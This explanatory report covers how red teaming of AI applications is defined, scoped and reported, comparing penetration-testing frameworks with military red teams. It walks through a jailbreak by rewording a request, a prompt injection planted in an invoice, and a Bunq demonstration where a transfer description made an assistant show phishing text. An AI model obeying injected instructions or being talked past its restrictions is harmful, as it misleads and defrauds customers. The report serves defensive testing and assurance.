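# How red teaming of AI systems should be scoped, staffed and reported

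## What red teaming of an AI application is, and what its reports are used for

Red teaming of an AI system means attacking it on purpose, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The testers then write a report, which people who took no part in the test use to decide whether to launch a product, trust it with their money or take action against the company that runs it. The name comes from military war games, by way of computer security. The practice became widely known in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, thousands of people signed up to make eight large language models (programs that have learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text they receive) misbehave. Some contestants tried to get a model to give a wrong answer to a math problem, and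 others tried to get a fake credit card number. Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* (2023) noted that by October the term had come to cover any program that lets users look for prompts that produce bad results.

### The application and the model inside it

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot look up a fee or send money. A language model application is the product a company builds around the model, and much of what can go wrong for a customer depends on what the company has added.

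Take a bank that puts a support assistant in its mobile app. Customers write to it in ordinary language. It finds the account documents that bear on the question, answers, and can issue a small refund where the bank has charged a fee by mistake. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists the usual parts of such an application. With the refund function and the staff added, the bank's assistant consists of:

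- the system prompt, which holds the bank's standing instructions to the model: answer questions about accounts, be polite, never discuss another customer;
- an input filter, which screens each customer message before it reaches the model and can block it or strip out sensitive details;
- retrieval, a search function that pulls statements, letters and fee schedules from the bank's records and passes them to the model;
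- the model, which receives the instructions, the message and the documents together as text and composes a reply;
- the refund tool, ordinary software that pays out money when the model sends it a properly formed request;
- an output filter, which checks the reply before the customer sees it and may also check a refund request before the tool carries it out;
- permissions, which fix what records the search can open and how much the tool can pay;
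- employees, who take over hard cases and review refunds.

These parts can make up for each other's faults or make them worse. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that components that are each secure can add up to an insecure system. Engineers can also build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. Suppose a customer can talk the model into approving any refund. If the tool pays only against a real charge, and never more than $20, the bank loses little. But if the model follows every instruction perfectly and the search function opens the wrong folder, the customer gets a summary of a stranger's bank statement.

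A test of the model alone would exaggerate the refund problem and miss the wrong folder. Yet CSET (2025) reports that most red-teaming exercises examine models in isolation, and attributes this to testers' limited time and capacity. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, AI Verify Foundation's account of a pilot that paired 17 companies running AI applications with 16 testing firms, adds that the tolerance for error depends on the use. A clinic, for example, can accept less error than a customer service desk. Singapore's public exercises have moved toward applications. In 2024, IMDA had testers look for harmful stereotypes in models, and in 2026 it had more than 80 experts look for data leaks in applications.

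### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer or deployer has forbidden. Suppose the bank's system prompt restricts the assistant to banking. A customer asks for a limerick about a cat, and the assistant declines. The customer then asks for a short scene in which a cheerful bank clerk recites a limerick about a cat, and the assistant writes it. The customer got around the restriction by rewording the request, without breaking into any system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack in much the same way. The attacker starts with a request that the system ought to refuse, transforms it, for example by adding a phrase or encoding the text, and submits the result. A human or automatic judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The attack success rate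 is the fraction of attacks judged successful.

In a prompt injection, content that the application reads contains an instruction, and the model follows it as if it came from the user or the operator. For example, suppose a plumber attaches an invoice to a payment request, and the invoice is stored with the customer's account documents. Its small print includes an instruction to end every summary with the word "pineapple". When the customer asks the application what the payment was for, it answers correctly and then adds "pineapple".

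A more serious version worked at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a controlled demonstration in which the testers sent a transfer of two euro cents with instructions in its description field. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description too and displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. Bunq had filters, but the planted text resembled ordinary transaction data. This report comes from the testers, whose firm, Blue41, sells security for AI agents. They say they and the bank then confirmed the fixes worked.

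The attacker types the messages in the limerick example, but at Bunq the victim was typing and the attacker never had to open the assistant. A tester who works only through the chat window will therefore miss attacks like the one at Bunq.

### How red teaming differs from other checks

Companies use the names of their checks loosely, so the checks are easiest to tell apart by what each is meant to find. A red team looks for ways someone could deliberately make the assistant misbehave. At the bank, it might start with a goal, such as collecting refunds that aren't owed, and try one way after another to achieve it.

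A penetration test is narrower than red teaming. An authorized tester tries to find and exploit security flaws within an agreed scope and time, such as two weeks on the login page, the search permissions and the connection to the refund tool. The distinction has already become less clear in practice. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa, two officials at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), say the agency has begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models.

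A benchmark evaluation measures how well the application does on a fixed set of tasks. IMDA compares it to an exam with an answer sheet. The bank could ask the assistant the same 200 questions about fees after every update and compare the scores. This works for failures that someone has anticipated, but much less well for unexpected ones or for long conversations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) uses a banking chatbot as its example and says test inputs should stay within banking and finance. That limit is sound for a benchmark but seems too narrow for a red team, since an attacker has no reason to stay on topic.

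An audit checks whether the bank has suitable procedures and whether its people follow them. ISO, the international standards body, has drafted guidance for auditing how an organization manages information security. An auditor at the bank might check that somebody signs off on each change to the system prompt, and could do so without sending the assistant a message. Parsons complains in *AI Penetration Testing* that most organizations produce good governance documents but few find out whether their controls work under attack. He is a security consultant at LRQA, which has an interest in selling such testing, but his distinction between documenting controls and testing them is sound.

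### Official definitions that disagree

Governments have defined AI red teaming inconsistently. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) described it as structured testing for weaknesses in an AI system, often done in a controlled environment and with the system's developers. The order said dedicated teams using adversarial methods would "most often" do the work, which leaves room for other arrangements, and it counted discriminatory output as a flaw. It also distinguished an AI model, which is a component, from an AI system, a term broad enough to cover the bank's whole assistant. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law observed that security professionals usually use "red teaming" more narrowly, to mean imitating real attackers.

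Executive Order 14148 revoked that order on January 20, 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The revoked order's wording remains in *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute.

Spring and Bawa, writing for CISA, define AI red teaming as third-party safety and security evaluation and classify it as part of ordinary software testing. *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes it as a way for developers and providers to assess their system's safeguards from an attacker's viewpoint. IMDA's definition also includes friendly probing with harmless or muddled questions, but it covers only the content an application produces and leaves the rest of the software to cybersecurity teams.

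| Source | Who tests | Must testers take an attacker's part? | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House (revoked) | Often a dedicated team working with the developer | Usually, not always | Flaws of any kind, including discriminatory output |
| Spring and Bawa (CISA) | A third party | Not specified | Safety and security failures |
| Japan AISI | The developer or provider | Yes | Weak safeguards |
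| IMDA | Experts, ordinary users or both | No | Unsafe or unreliable content |

Suppose five bank employees spend a week typing honest but confused questions into the assistant, and it invents a fee. IMDA's definition of red teaming covers this exercise, and the White House's arguably did. Japan AISI's definition excludes it because nobody took an attacker's viewpoint, and CISA's excludes it because the testers work for the bank. The bank could still describe the assistant as "red teamed" on its website. In April 2025 ISO/IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, with terminology and reporting procedures in its scope, but it lists no published text.

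### Who relies on a report

The bank is the first reader of its own report, which it uses to find faults to repair and to help decide whether to launch. A long list of faults can mislead it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many successful injections may be the same attack repeated. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left AI agents (applications that can act through tools) easier to hijack.

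Customers want to draw a much broader conclusion, that their money and records are safe with the assistant, but they usually have the least information. Some deployers let outsiders publish test results partly for customers' benefit. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes an outside test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, and the firm argues that such tests build trust among users. They may, but that trust isn't worth much if it rises merely because a test took place, regardless of the results.

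To judge whether the company is managing its risks, a regulator needs the findings and a record of what the company did about them. Under Executive Order 14110, test results were to go to the government for review before a new model was released, Axios reported. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, calls for regular external security reviews and frequent red teaming, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The company that built the bank's model may therefore have to produce evidence under that chapter, while the bank that connected the model to a refund tool does not. A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, is more relevant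 to the bank. Under that standard, operators should test a system again before they deploy it, according to *Europe's New AI Security Standard* by HackerOne, which sells such tests.

An insurer pricing cover for the bank needs to know how often losses will occur and how large they will be. A red-team report may help with the size, since it can show how much money one successful attack would move. It is of little use for estimating frequency, because testers choose attacks that look promising, and their success rate doesn't measure how many criminals will try.

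The public mostly wants to know whether a system is safe. According to CSET's 2025 analysis, people often take a promise to red-team a model for safety as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. A test can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, and its result describes the system at one time and under particular conditions. If the bank later rewrites its system prompt or its supplier replaces the model, the result no longer describes the assistant that customers use.

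### Four views of what to borrow

People who want more dependable reports disagree about which field to learn from. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teaming is cyber red teaming in a new domain and should adopt that field's written rules of engagement, imitation of realistic attackers and procedures for disclosing flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) draws on the older military practice, in which a red team challenges a plan and the assumptions behind it. At the bank, that would include asking why a chatbot should pay refunds at all.

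Chouldechova and colleagues treat red-team results as measurements and object that people routinely compare attack success rates that do not measure the same thing. Other critics go further and call much of the practice security theater. Still others think credibility has to come from outside the company. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), for example, argues for public, third-party red teaming and notes that there have been few attempts to put it into practice.

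A bank could satisfy several of these camps at once by hiring outsiders who follow a security standard and measure carefully. But some of the camps' practices conflict. Measurement requires a fixed procedure, while a tester imitating an attacker changes plans whenever they are blocked. Security teams withhold the details of a flaw until the owner has repaired it, but an outsider would need those details to check the report.

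## The case for following penetration-testing standards

Sinha and colleagues start from the point that a thief who wants a bank's money doesn't care whether the weak point is the language model or the login page. They call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. When companies moved onto the internet, and later adopted cloud services and internet-connected devices, security testers kept their procedures and learned the new technology. On this view, they can do the same with language models.

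### Testing the whole application

A real attacker would try both the model and the software around it and use whichever failed first, so testers who attack only one of them don't imitate a real attack. Microsoft describes how its own AI red team found a server-side request forgery flaw in an application that uses generative AI to process video. This old kind of web flaw lets an attacker make a company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf, and someone could have used it to gain greater privileges on the system.

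The bank's assistant could have a similar problem. If its search function accepts whatever account number the app sends, a customer who alters the number could read another customer's statement. A team that spent two weeks on jailbreaks would probably not test for this.

Security testers already have the procedures that Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt, along with well-maintained toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Adapting these should take less work than inventing replacements. It might also correct some bad habits in jailbreak research. The paper repeats the criticism that jailbreak researchers prize small gains in attack success rate and seldom ask whether an attacker could have found the same forbidden content with a web search.

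Both sides also have duties in security testing. The testers keep to the agreed limits and make a fair case for how serious each flaw is, and the system's owner works with them on a fix. One example of what can go wrong without such coordination involves a method for extracting training data from language models. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

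Security teams would in turn need people who understand how models fail and, for some questions, a psychologist, a chemist or a virologist. They would also have to look after testers who spend their days reading disturbing output, which is rarely a problem in conventional penetration testing.

### What each group leaves out of its papers

The main evidence that the two fields have grown apart comes from a review by largely the same authors, who compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. They recorded which stages of an engagement each paper reported. None of the AI papers reported agreeing on terms before the test, scanning the target, analyzing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting conventional software. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

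The gap is striking, but it describes only published work. An academic who tries jailbreaks on a public chatbot has no client to agree terms with, and a consultant who has a client often can't publish. The figures for AI components probably also reflect how papers are labeled, since a paper is likely to count as AI red teaming because it attacks a model. So the comparison is good evidence that the two research communities work separately, but weaker evidence about what a paid team would do at a bank. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* endorses the same conclusion, but it appears to summarize this comparison without adding its own count.

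### CISA's version of the argument

Spring and Bawa, two CISA officials, class AI red teaming as part of ordinary software testing. By this they mean testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which engineers have used for more than four decades to check that software is fit for its purpose. They accept that testers will need new tools and techniques, but they reject a separate testing regime, which would have companies run two parallel processes to reach similar ends.

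This differs from Sinha and colleagues' claim, although the two are easy to confuse. A penetration tester plays an opponent, while a software tester also looks for failures that nobody intended, such as brakes that respond too late on a wet road. The difference matters when the harms don't involve an attacker.

### The phases of a penetration test

The basic reference for US federal agencies is NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which other organizations may use voluntarily. It divides a penetration test into four phases.

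In the planning phase, before any testing begins, the testers and the organization set rules and goals, and management approves them in writing. The bank might name the refund tool and the search function as targets and restrict the testers to dummy customer accounts.

During discovery, testers first find out what systems exist, what software they run and who works on them. They then compare their findings with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Automated scanners do this faster, but people can spot new or obscure flaws that scanners miss.

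In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the flaws they suspect, since a scanner can show only that a flaw may exist. A successful attack often gives them partial access, and they return to the discovery phase to learn more with it. At the bank, they might get the assistant to reveal the name of an internal folder and then check whether the search function will open it.

Reporting runs alongside the other three phases. It starts with the written rules, continues with logs and progress reports, and ends with a document that describes each vulnerability, rates its risk and recommends a remedy. Scarfone and colleagues want a log entry for every action, with the time, the tester, the tool, the command and the target. This log lets the bank tell its testers from a real intruder who attacks in the same week.

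The guide also advises organizations to look for root causes after a test, because a single flaw often points to a bad process. If the search function opened the wrong folder because nobody reviews changes to permissions, correcting that one folder leaves the bank exposed to the next mistake. The guide says a test team can verify the fixes only by running a "mirror copy" of the original test.

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard covers similar ground in more steps. Practitioners wrote it as a community, and Nexus SecOps' *Penetration Testing Methodology*, an online training text, recommends it for general network and application tests. It has seven phases:

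- pre-engagement interactions, in which client and testers agree on scope, schedule, contacts and permission;
- intelligence gathering, which covers what an attacker could learn about the target, much of it from public sources;
- threat modeling, in which the testers work out which assets matter and who would want them;
- vulnerability analysis, the search for flaws;
- exploitation, in which the testers use a flaw to get in;
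- post-exploitation, in which they establish what that access is worth and how far it extends, and then clean up after themselves;
- reporting, with a summary for managers and technical detail for the people who will make the repairs.

Post-exploitation is the phase that chatbot testers are most likely to skip. Suppose the refund tool caps each payment at $20 but doesn't check it against a real charge, and a tester talks the assistant into one refund that isn't owed. Many testers would write that up as a successful jailbreak and move on. A penetration tester would ask whether it works again. If it works a thousand times before anybody at the bank notices, the loss is $20,000, and the finding is as much about the missing daily limit and alarm as about the model.

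### How European authorities test banks

Banks in the European Union may face a much heavier test, called a threat-led penetration test, in which testers secretly attack a firm's live systems using the methods of criminals or spies who might plausibly target it. The European Central Bank (ECB) describes these tests in its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes them compulsory for the financial firms that authorities select, and Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 sets out the detailed requirements. The ECB wrote the framework so that a firm that follows it will also comply with DORA, provided it meets the formal requirements of its own authority.

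An ordinary penetration test tends to examine one system in isolation. This one examines whether the whole organization can keep attackers out, notice them and respond. It depends on keeping several roles apart:

| Role | Who fills it | What they do | Do they know about the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few trusted people at the bank | Plan the test, manage its risks and stop it if necessary | Yes |
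| Threat intelligence provider | An outside firm | Research who might attack the bank, and how | Yes |
| Red team testers | Usually an outside firm | Plan and carry out the attacks | Yes |
| Test manager | An official from the authority | Check that the test follows the framework and approve its main documents | Yes |
| Blue team | The bank's other staff and those of its suppliers | Defend the bank as on any other day | No |

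Because someone else researches the adversary, the testers can't just choose the attacks they are best at. Keeping the test secret deals with another problem Scarfone and colleagues describe, which is that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten their settings and loosen them again afterwards.

**Preparation** takes up to six months. The bank lists its critical or important functions, those whose disruption would seriously harm its finances, its services or its compliance with the law. For each system behind those functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", a goal for the testers such as altering a payment record. An assistant that pays small refunds may well not count as critical. But the testers may enter through any of the bank's systems, so they could still attack the assistant to reach the account records behind it. The test could easily miss an assistant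 that misleads customers about their fees without giving anyone a route to something critical.

**Threat intelligence** takes another four to six weeks. The outside provider drafts a range of scenarios, and the head of the control team selects at least three. Together, the selected scenarios must include attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity of data and confidentiality. The ECB lets the bank use one scenario not based on intelligence about known attackers, so that testers can try methods they expect to see in future. A bank with a new AI assistant could use that scenario to test a prompt injection hidden in a customer's documents.

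The testers spend two or three weeks writing a detailed plan, then begin active testing, which lasts at least 12 weeks. The period is long because real attackers may prepare for months, and the testers need time to get in, move through the bank's systems and reach their flags. They meet the control team and the test manager at least weekly. If they get stuck, the control team can help them. If a defender catches them, the control team tries to find a way to continue the test in secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders can carry on together in the open, and that time still counts toward the 12 weeks.

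Testers who attack a live system could crash a service or expose real customers' data. Where that is a risk, Scarfone and colleagues suggest considering a copy of the system instead, though they warn that a copy usually differs from the original, so tests on it can miss flaws. If the system is an AI application, its supplier may also update the model during the 12 weeks, and an attack that failed in the second week could work in the tenth. The testers would have to record which version they were attacking each time.

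**Closure** begins when the control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers have four weeks to deliver their report. The defenders have until ten weeks after the end of active testing to deliver theirs, which covers what they detected at each step of the attack. The two teams then replay the attack together, discuss what each of them saw, and hold a joint exercise to consider attacks there was no time to try. For the bank's assistant, this could show whether anybody would have noticed 40 refund requests from one account in one night, which no test of the model can show.

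After the test manager has assessed both reports, the bank has eight weeks to produce a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan must state the root cause, the proposed remedy, who is responsible for it, when they should finish and what the bank risks if the weakness isn't fixed.

### What the authority signs

At the end, the authority signs an attestation that the test followed the framework, but it doesn't give the bank a pass or fail. The attestation lists the dates, the number of days of active testing, the functions in scope and any that the testers didn't reach. It also records whether the bank used its own staff as testers, whether the outside firms met the required standards and which documents the authority examined. If the test manager invalidates the test for foul play or a breach of secrecy, the authority issues no attestation.

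The attestation therefore confirms how the test was run, not whether the bank is secure. Readers learn who attacked the bank and for how long, which is much more than they would learn from a website's claim that an assistant has been "red teamed". They don't learn what the testers found. The attestation is enough for a supervisor who also receives the summary and the remediation plan, but a customer who sees nothing else would know little about whether the bank is safe. The ECB describes these tests as snapshots meant to help a firm improve. Leaving out the grade has some merit, since a bank that could fail would have a reason to push for easy scenarios.

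The threat intelligence provider must always come from outside the firm. Banks that DORA classes as significant must also use outside testers for every test. Other firms may use their own staff as testers in exceptional circumstances, with the test manager's prior approval, but not for a third test in a row. An in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past year.

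All this is too slow and expensive to be a bank's only test of an AI application. The ECB's normal interval between tests is three years, but the bank may rewrite its system prompt every month. The NIST guide is more helpful here, suggesting that an annual penetration test may be enough if the organization regularly runs cheaper checks in between.

### Is AI a different kind of thing?

Some people in the field reject the comparison with penetration testing. They think AI systems are fundamentally different from other software, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly. Some want separate reporting centers and bounty programs for AI flaws. In Peterson's *AI Red Teaming: Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* (2025), an article from a company that sells AI security, the panelist Gavin Klondike calls AI red teaming "more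 holistic than traditional red teaming" because it covers safety and ethics as well as security.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems differ in kind from conventional software, they have the same kinds of vulnerabilities. Attackers take the easiest route, which may run through the model, the software or the connection between them. This is a good argument against testing models in isolation, but it doesn't settle what testers should do about flaws that nobody can fix, behavior that varies from one attempt to the next, or harm without an attacker.

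#### Flaws without a patch

A programmer can often fix an ordinary security flaw with a small change to the code, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, for over a decade, but Sinha and colleagues report little progress in making models resist them. Prompt injection also stems from a basic limitation of models, which, as Microsoft explains, often have trouble telling the system's instructions from a user's data.

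The reply is that security engineers have dealt with unpatchable flaws before. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider impossible to remove in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, is insecure by design and too widely used to replace. In both cases engineers block the attacks they know about, make new ones harder to carry out and add further layers of defense. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI, and suggest recording an unpatchable weakness as a class, with each working attack as a separate entry under it.

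The precedents show that security teams can cope with such flaws, but most flaws in conventional software do get fixed. In language models, flaws that can't be fully fixed are closer to the norm. The bank's remediation plan therefore can't promise to fix prompt injection by March, but it can promise that by then the tool will reject any refund that doesn't match a real charge, whatever request the model sends. A penetration tester can check this in the usual way because the tool is ordinary software.

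The discovery phase is also less useful for AI systems. A tester can look up whether the bank's web server is a version with a known flaw, but has to try a certain kind of request to find out whether this model, with this system prompt and these filters, will comply with it.

#### Behavior that varies

A language model may give different answers to the same question, but Spring and Bawa respond that software has always been unpredictable. Their best example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in the 1980s. The fault was a race condition, in which a program carries out operations in the wrong order. Small differences in timing determine whether such faults appear, so engineers often struggle to reproduce them. Spring and Bawa also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX, where changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker total control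 of the machine.

Their use of Rice's theorem to support the heading that software is "fundamentally probabilistic" is less convincing. The theorem says that no general method can determine, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. This limits what anyone can prove in advance. It applies equally to a program that gives the same output every time, so it doesn't show that ordinary software behaves like a language model.

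Still, the race condition shows that testers have dealt with intermittent faults before. They will meet them more often in AI systems, and the difference is clearest in the retest. Suppose a certain message gets an undeserved refund from the assistant one time in 20. After the bank changes its filter, the testers send the message again and the assistant refuses. That refusal is almost no evidence of a repair, since the assistant would have refused 95% of the time with the old filter. If each attempt is independent, the testers need 59 refusals in a row to bring the chance that an unrepaired assistant would produce them below 5%. The retest therefore has to repeat the original test exactly, many times, and the log has to include the failed attempts along with the one that worked. This is a fairly easy amendment to the standard. Sinha and colleagues already ask security teams to design tests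 for systems that behave differently from one run to the next.

#### Harm without a break-in

A threat-led test built around availability, integrity and confidentiality does not obviously cover harms that involve no break-in or data leak. For example, the assistant might give worse advice to customers who write in imperfect English, or say something cruel to someone who is desperate about their debts.

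Sinha and colleagues concede that cyber red teams mainly look for harm to organizations, such as lost money or reputation, and that AI also raises risks to individuals and society. They propose bringing in experts on the relevant harm, which would help a team recognize a cruel answer. But a team can't use their central argument, that attackers take the easiest path, to decide where to look for harm that involves no attacker.

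Spring and Bawa have a better answer, because the Therac-25 had no attacker either. Medical devices, aircraft and water systems have long needed tests for dangerous failures as well as for break-ins. Harm without an attacker is therefore no reason to treat AI as something other than software, though it is a reason to doubt that penetration-testing standards are sufficient. The bank could follow the NIST guide fully, pass every retest and still know nothing about how its assistant treats customers who aren't trying to attack it.

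## The case for military-style red teams that challenge assumptions

Penetration testers find out whether someone can abuse the bank's refund tool, but they aren't hired to ask whether the bank should have built it. Subhabrata Majumdar, Brian Pendleton and Abhishek Gupta argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that a red team should start with that question. They see red teaming as a critical-thinking exercise in which managers, lawyers and subject experts work with engineers to identify what the company has done, or neglected to do, that could make a product fail in real use. They think AI companies that attack only finished systems start too late, because some failures come from decisions made before anyone wrote code.

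### From the first idea to retirement

Majumdar and his co-authors divide red teaming into two levels. One level, system-level red teaming, covers the whole project in seven stages. The table adapts some of their questions to the bank.

| Stage | What a red team might ask about the assistant |
|---|---|
| Inception | Does this job need AI, or would a simple refund rule do? What must the assistant never do? |
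| Design | How might customers game it, or come to rely on it too much? |
| Data | Which customers are rare in the data? Who could tamper with it? |
| Development | Could a compromised software library get into the product? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, does the bank lose one function or the whole assistant? |
| Maintenance | Would anyone notice if the answers slowly got worse? |
| Retirement | What happens to the stored conversations, and which other systems still depend on the assistant? |

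Model-level red teaming tests the language model alone. Testers look for the limits of what it can do, try unusual cases that might cause unexpected behavior, and search for risks before launch. Majumdar and colleagues want people from different communities to take part, since a model may fail them in different ways and they may disagree about what counts as harm.

The system-level reviewers and the model's testers should share their findings with each other. If the reviewers find that many of the assistant's users are behind on their debts, the testers should try conversations about debt. If the testers find that the model invents fees, the bank should reconsider whether to let it quote fees at all.

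The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of the whole scheme. It acknowledges that companies would have to reorganize to carry it out, that security practices may not transfer well to AI, and that much of the necessary software doesn't exist yet. The scheme's breadth is also a problem. A bank's risk, legal and audit staff should be asking many of these questions anyway, and if all their work counts as red teaming, customers learn even less from being told that the assistant has been "red teamed".

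The paper also claims that red teaming began as a way to challenge a project's assumptions before approval, but the history it gives doesn't support this. That history starts with Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In both, the red side was an opponent to beat. Most of the units that the paper describes as challenging their own side's thinking came later, after intelligence failures. This newer practice could still be the better model for AI.

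### Three military jobs with one name

*The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defense secretary, uses "red team" for surrogate enemies, devil's advocates and some advisory boards. The board treats attacks on computer networks as one way of playing the enemy. But red teams that attack networks have their own funders and their own arrangements for following up on their findings, so they are worth distinguishing from teams that play the enemy in war games.

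#### Playing the enemy

The command that runs a war game or training exercise commissions an opposing force. Its players answer to the exercise's controllers, who can overrule them, and don't simply invent an enemy to suit themselves. In 1999 the US Army set up an office that writes guidance, with much help from outside experts, on what its opposing forces should consist of and how they should behave. Units in training use the results to improve their skills, while the organizers of an experiment use them to judge a new way of fighting.

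The Defense Science Board warns that red team players may fail to capture the enemy's culture and instead produce a mirror image of their own side. They may also have too few resources to give the other side an interesting fight.

#### Challenging plans and analysis

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) reserves "red team" for a group that examines an organization's own plans and assumptions. It calls a group that adopts an enemy's viewpoint a "red cell". The CIA's Red Cell, despite its name, is known for writing contrary analysis.

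A sponsor commissions the team, sets its question and scope, and gives it the authority to do the work. The sponsor must be prepared to act on the answer. The ministry recommends four to eight members, ideally six. Some should know the subject very well, and others should be good analytical thinkers who know nothing about it. The team gives its report or briefing to the sponsor, who will probably share it with the people who wrote the plan. The ministry asks for criticism that is fair and impersonal but doesn't leave out hard truths.

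Some organizations keep a permanent unit to challenge their assumptions. Britain's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge gives independent advice to the defence secretary, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post. The US Army instead set up a school at Fort Leavenworth, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, to teach officers and officials how to question assumptions and bring contrary views into planning.

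Israel created a unit called Ipcha Mistabra, "the opposite side", after Israeli analysts wrongly agreed before the 1973 Yom Kippur War that Arab troop movements posed no threat. The better-known idea of a "tenth man", who must disagree whenever everyone else agrees, draws heavily on the film *World War Z*. People writing about AI often cite these units, sometimes on weak evidence. *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise*, a blog version of a history by Pendleton, Gupta and Majumdar, relies on Wikipedia for both the CIA and the Israeli unit.

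#### Attacking networks

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, pays for teams from the armed services to attack military networks during major exercises. DOT&E says Congress directed it to carry out these evaluations. Separate teams from military test agencies and federally funded research centers plan the assessments and analyze the results.

DOT&E reported in 2019 that the assessment teams told the network's owner exactly how they had found and used each weakness, offered help with repairs, and came back to check that the same attack no longer worked. A devil's advocate can't offer such a clear retest, because a decision often can't be rerun.

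Even the Pentagon is short of skilled attackers. DOT&E's red teams carried out 45 assessments in fiscal year 2021, but Breaking Defense (2022), a trade news site, quotes the office as saying that the military's teams were "stretched thin by high demand" and could not routinely imitate the most sophisticated attackers. DOT&E has also reported losing cyber operators to private employers that offer high salaries and remote work. A bank that promises to imitate a hostile state's hackers should therefore explain how it recruited people with the necessary skills.

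### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over a military red team concerns an experiment that U.S. Joint Forces Command ran in the summer of 2002 to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly with better information and closely coordinated military, diplomatic and economic pressure. The experiment involved more than 13,500 service members at 25 locations and combined live forces with computer simulations. In *Millennium Challenge*, Zenko (2015) calls it the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history up to that time. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that gets government records released, puts the cost at $250 million.

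Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the enemy force. The Pentagon declassified part of his report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), in 2024, 11 years after a researcher asked for it.

Van Riper knew that the American side, called Blue, was good at intercepting electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and used flashing lights to signal aircraft from his control towers. When Blue sent him demands with a deadline, he took the deadline as the likely date of an attack and struck first, with coordinated attacks from the air, the sea and missile launchers. According to the National Security Archive, his forces beat the simulated battle group in ten minutes.

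The two sides then disagreed about the damage. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare judged that Blue had lost several major warships and four amphibious ships. The simulation later turned out to have a fault that had stopped Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. The officer removed all the hits from those missiles, which saved only one ship. But the controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper says they based the figure on the number of ships Blue needed to carry on.

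After play resumed, the controllers tightened the limits on Red. Red already could not start major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., reportedly because the controllers had too few staff for a night shift. On July 29 they let Blue's land forces attack at night but allowed Red's only to defend themselves.

That day the exercise director also began giving orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. The controllers had Red air defenses turn on their radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and planned to switch off any that survived. Later they scripted the surrender of two islands because Blue lacked the forces to attack all four that Red held. When Blue couldn't find Van Riper's character in the simulation, they scripted its location each day until Blue killed the character on August 9, as planned. In a leaked e-mail that Slate quotes, Van Riper called the exercise "almost entirely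 scripted".

General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave the official side that September in a Pentagon briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said the opposing force could think freely but had limits on how it could act, because an experiment has limited time and has to get through certain events. Live troops are harder to reset than simulated units, and the services could spare some equipment only briefly because they needed it for real operations. A planned parachute landing might never have taken place if it had waited for Blue to wear down Red's defenses by its own efforts.

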